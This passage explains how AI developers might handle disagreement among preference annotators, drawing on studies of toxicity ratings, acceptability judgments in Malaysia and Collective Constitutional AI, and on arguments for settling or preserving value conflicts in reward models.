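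The 53% is weaker evidence for preserving disagreement than it appears. Averaging each response's ratings into a single number worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the benefit may come from retaining degrees of toxicity and reducing random error. The amount of training data also differed. If raters disagreed on 85% of responses, requiring full agreement leaves only about 15%.

Lower toxicity also does not mean that a model represents people better. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whose ratings are the standard. To test whether a method preserves different views, a developer should ask each group how satisfied it is with the resulting model.

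### When several responses are acceptable

Some conflicts appear only because annotators have to choose one winner. *Hidden Consensus* tested this in Malaysia with 20 participants and 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Three people read three responses to each prompt and marked each response acceptable or unacceptable. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one response that most of them accepted. One of the three response positions won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

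To illustrate the problem, the paper uses a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963 when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Annotators may split if they must choose one date, but they might all accept an answer that explains both.

The 79% figure shows that participants were fairly accepting, not that they shared a hidden agreement about particular responses. They accepted 65% of all the responses they rated. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some discarded responses offered a coherent practical or cultural point of view.

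Before training a model to favor one response over another, a developer should ask annotators whether they would accept the response they rejected. If many wouldn't, the annotators have a real conflict. If most would, the developer can reward both responses about equally and let the model choose between them based on style or context.

### Writing shared principles

A developer can also ask the public to help write the guidelines. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. After moderation, there were 275 statements. The voting tool Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

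consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. One with 99% in the first group and 60% in the second scores 0.59, even if the first group is much larger. The researchers kept statements scoring above roughly 0.72, which takes about 85% support in each group. They chose that cut-off so the public constitution would contain as many ideas as the one Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The formula gets stricter as the number of groups grows, so with five groups, 90% support in each gives a score of 0.59.

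Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics.

The method works well for finding considerations that most people share, but it doesn't show how to weigh them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. A developer who wants public input on these trade-offs should ask people to judge specific conflicts between principles.

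### Settling value conflicts or preserving them

Researchers disagree about whether developers should settle such conflicts in their guidelines or preserve them in the model. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue for preserving them. They see differences between annotators as an expression of human pluralism, worth keeping for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself) even when doing so doesn't improve a model's performance. They want developers to publish individual annotators' preferences and recruit annotators who reflect the population a model will serve.

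Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that discarding a minority's verdicts can make a system less accurate as well as less fair, including on factual tasks, because the minority may have evidence or experience that the majority lacks. They limit this claim to relevant disagreement. They also distinguish belonging to a group from having the knowledge that its members' experience can bring, so filling a demographic quota isn't enough to obtain that knowledge.

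One reason to settle conflicts between annotators with written rules is that a chatbot often has to respond in one way. Rules also make its behaviour predictable, give annotators a standard to apply and let critics see what the developer decided. They avoid preserving as points of view what are really non-attitudes, answers given by people who have no real opinion on the question. But a few employees may decide a question on which the public is divided, and the resulting labels will make their decision look like consensus.

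Preserving conflicts requires more annotators, more judgments from each of them and sometimes several models. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce users' existing views. Someone at the company also still decides which views to include and who receives which answer.

Whether to let users choose or set one rule for everyone can sensibly depend on who bears the consequences. If people disagree about the length of an answer, the user should usually choose, because nobody else is affected. If they disagree about whether to explain how to make a weapon, letting each user choose would leave the decision to the person most likely to misuse the explanation. The developer needs to set a rule in that case and should be open about having done so. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank suggest the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. A developer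 could likewise enforce one guideline while keeping the minority's verdicts and reasons for the next revision.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose the developer sees the original 60/40 split and decides that the guidelines are unclear, when annotators understand them but have different priorities. The developer adds a rule that the response recommending a pharmacist is always better. Annotators follow it, and 95% now choose B.

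| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 60% | 5% |
| Two random annotators agree | 52% | 90.5% |
| Fitted difference in reward | 0.41 for A | 2.94 for B |

Nobody has changed their mind about which response is better, even though the data has improved enormously by the usual measures. The reward model now has very strong evidence for a choice that most annotators opposed. The developer may have good reasons for the rule, such as the risk of an overdose, and it should defend the rule on those grounds rather than describe it as a clarification or as what people prefer. Before adopting the rule, the developer can ask annotators whether it states what they already meant. If many say it doesn't, the developer is choosing between values.

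The opposite mistake is to treat a factual error as a point of view worth preserving. If 40% of annotators believe an incorrect dose is right, a mixture of reward models could give their belief a weight of 0.4. A chatbot that picked one of those models at random for each user, according to the weights, would recommend the wrong dose to two users in five. Soft labels would do less damage but would still weaken the reward for the correct answer.

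Mistaking a difference in perception for a difference in weights can also be harmful. If a developer assumes that outsiders and community members hear the same hostility in a joke but one group minds it more, the developer may compromise by removing half the jokes. Asking people who know the dialect what the jokes mean would be fairer and more accurate.

Any of these diagnoses may be wrong, so the developer should keep the original verdicts, the annotator identifiers and the version of the guidelines each annotator saw. It can then retrain the reward model under a different diagnosis. If it keeps only the majority labels, it will have to collect the data again.
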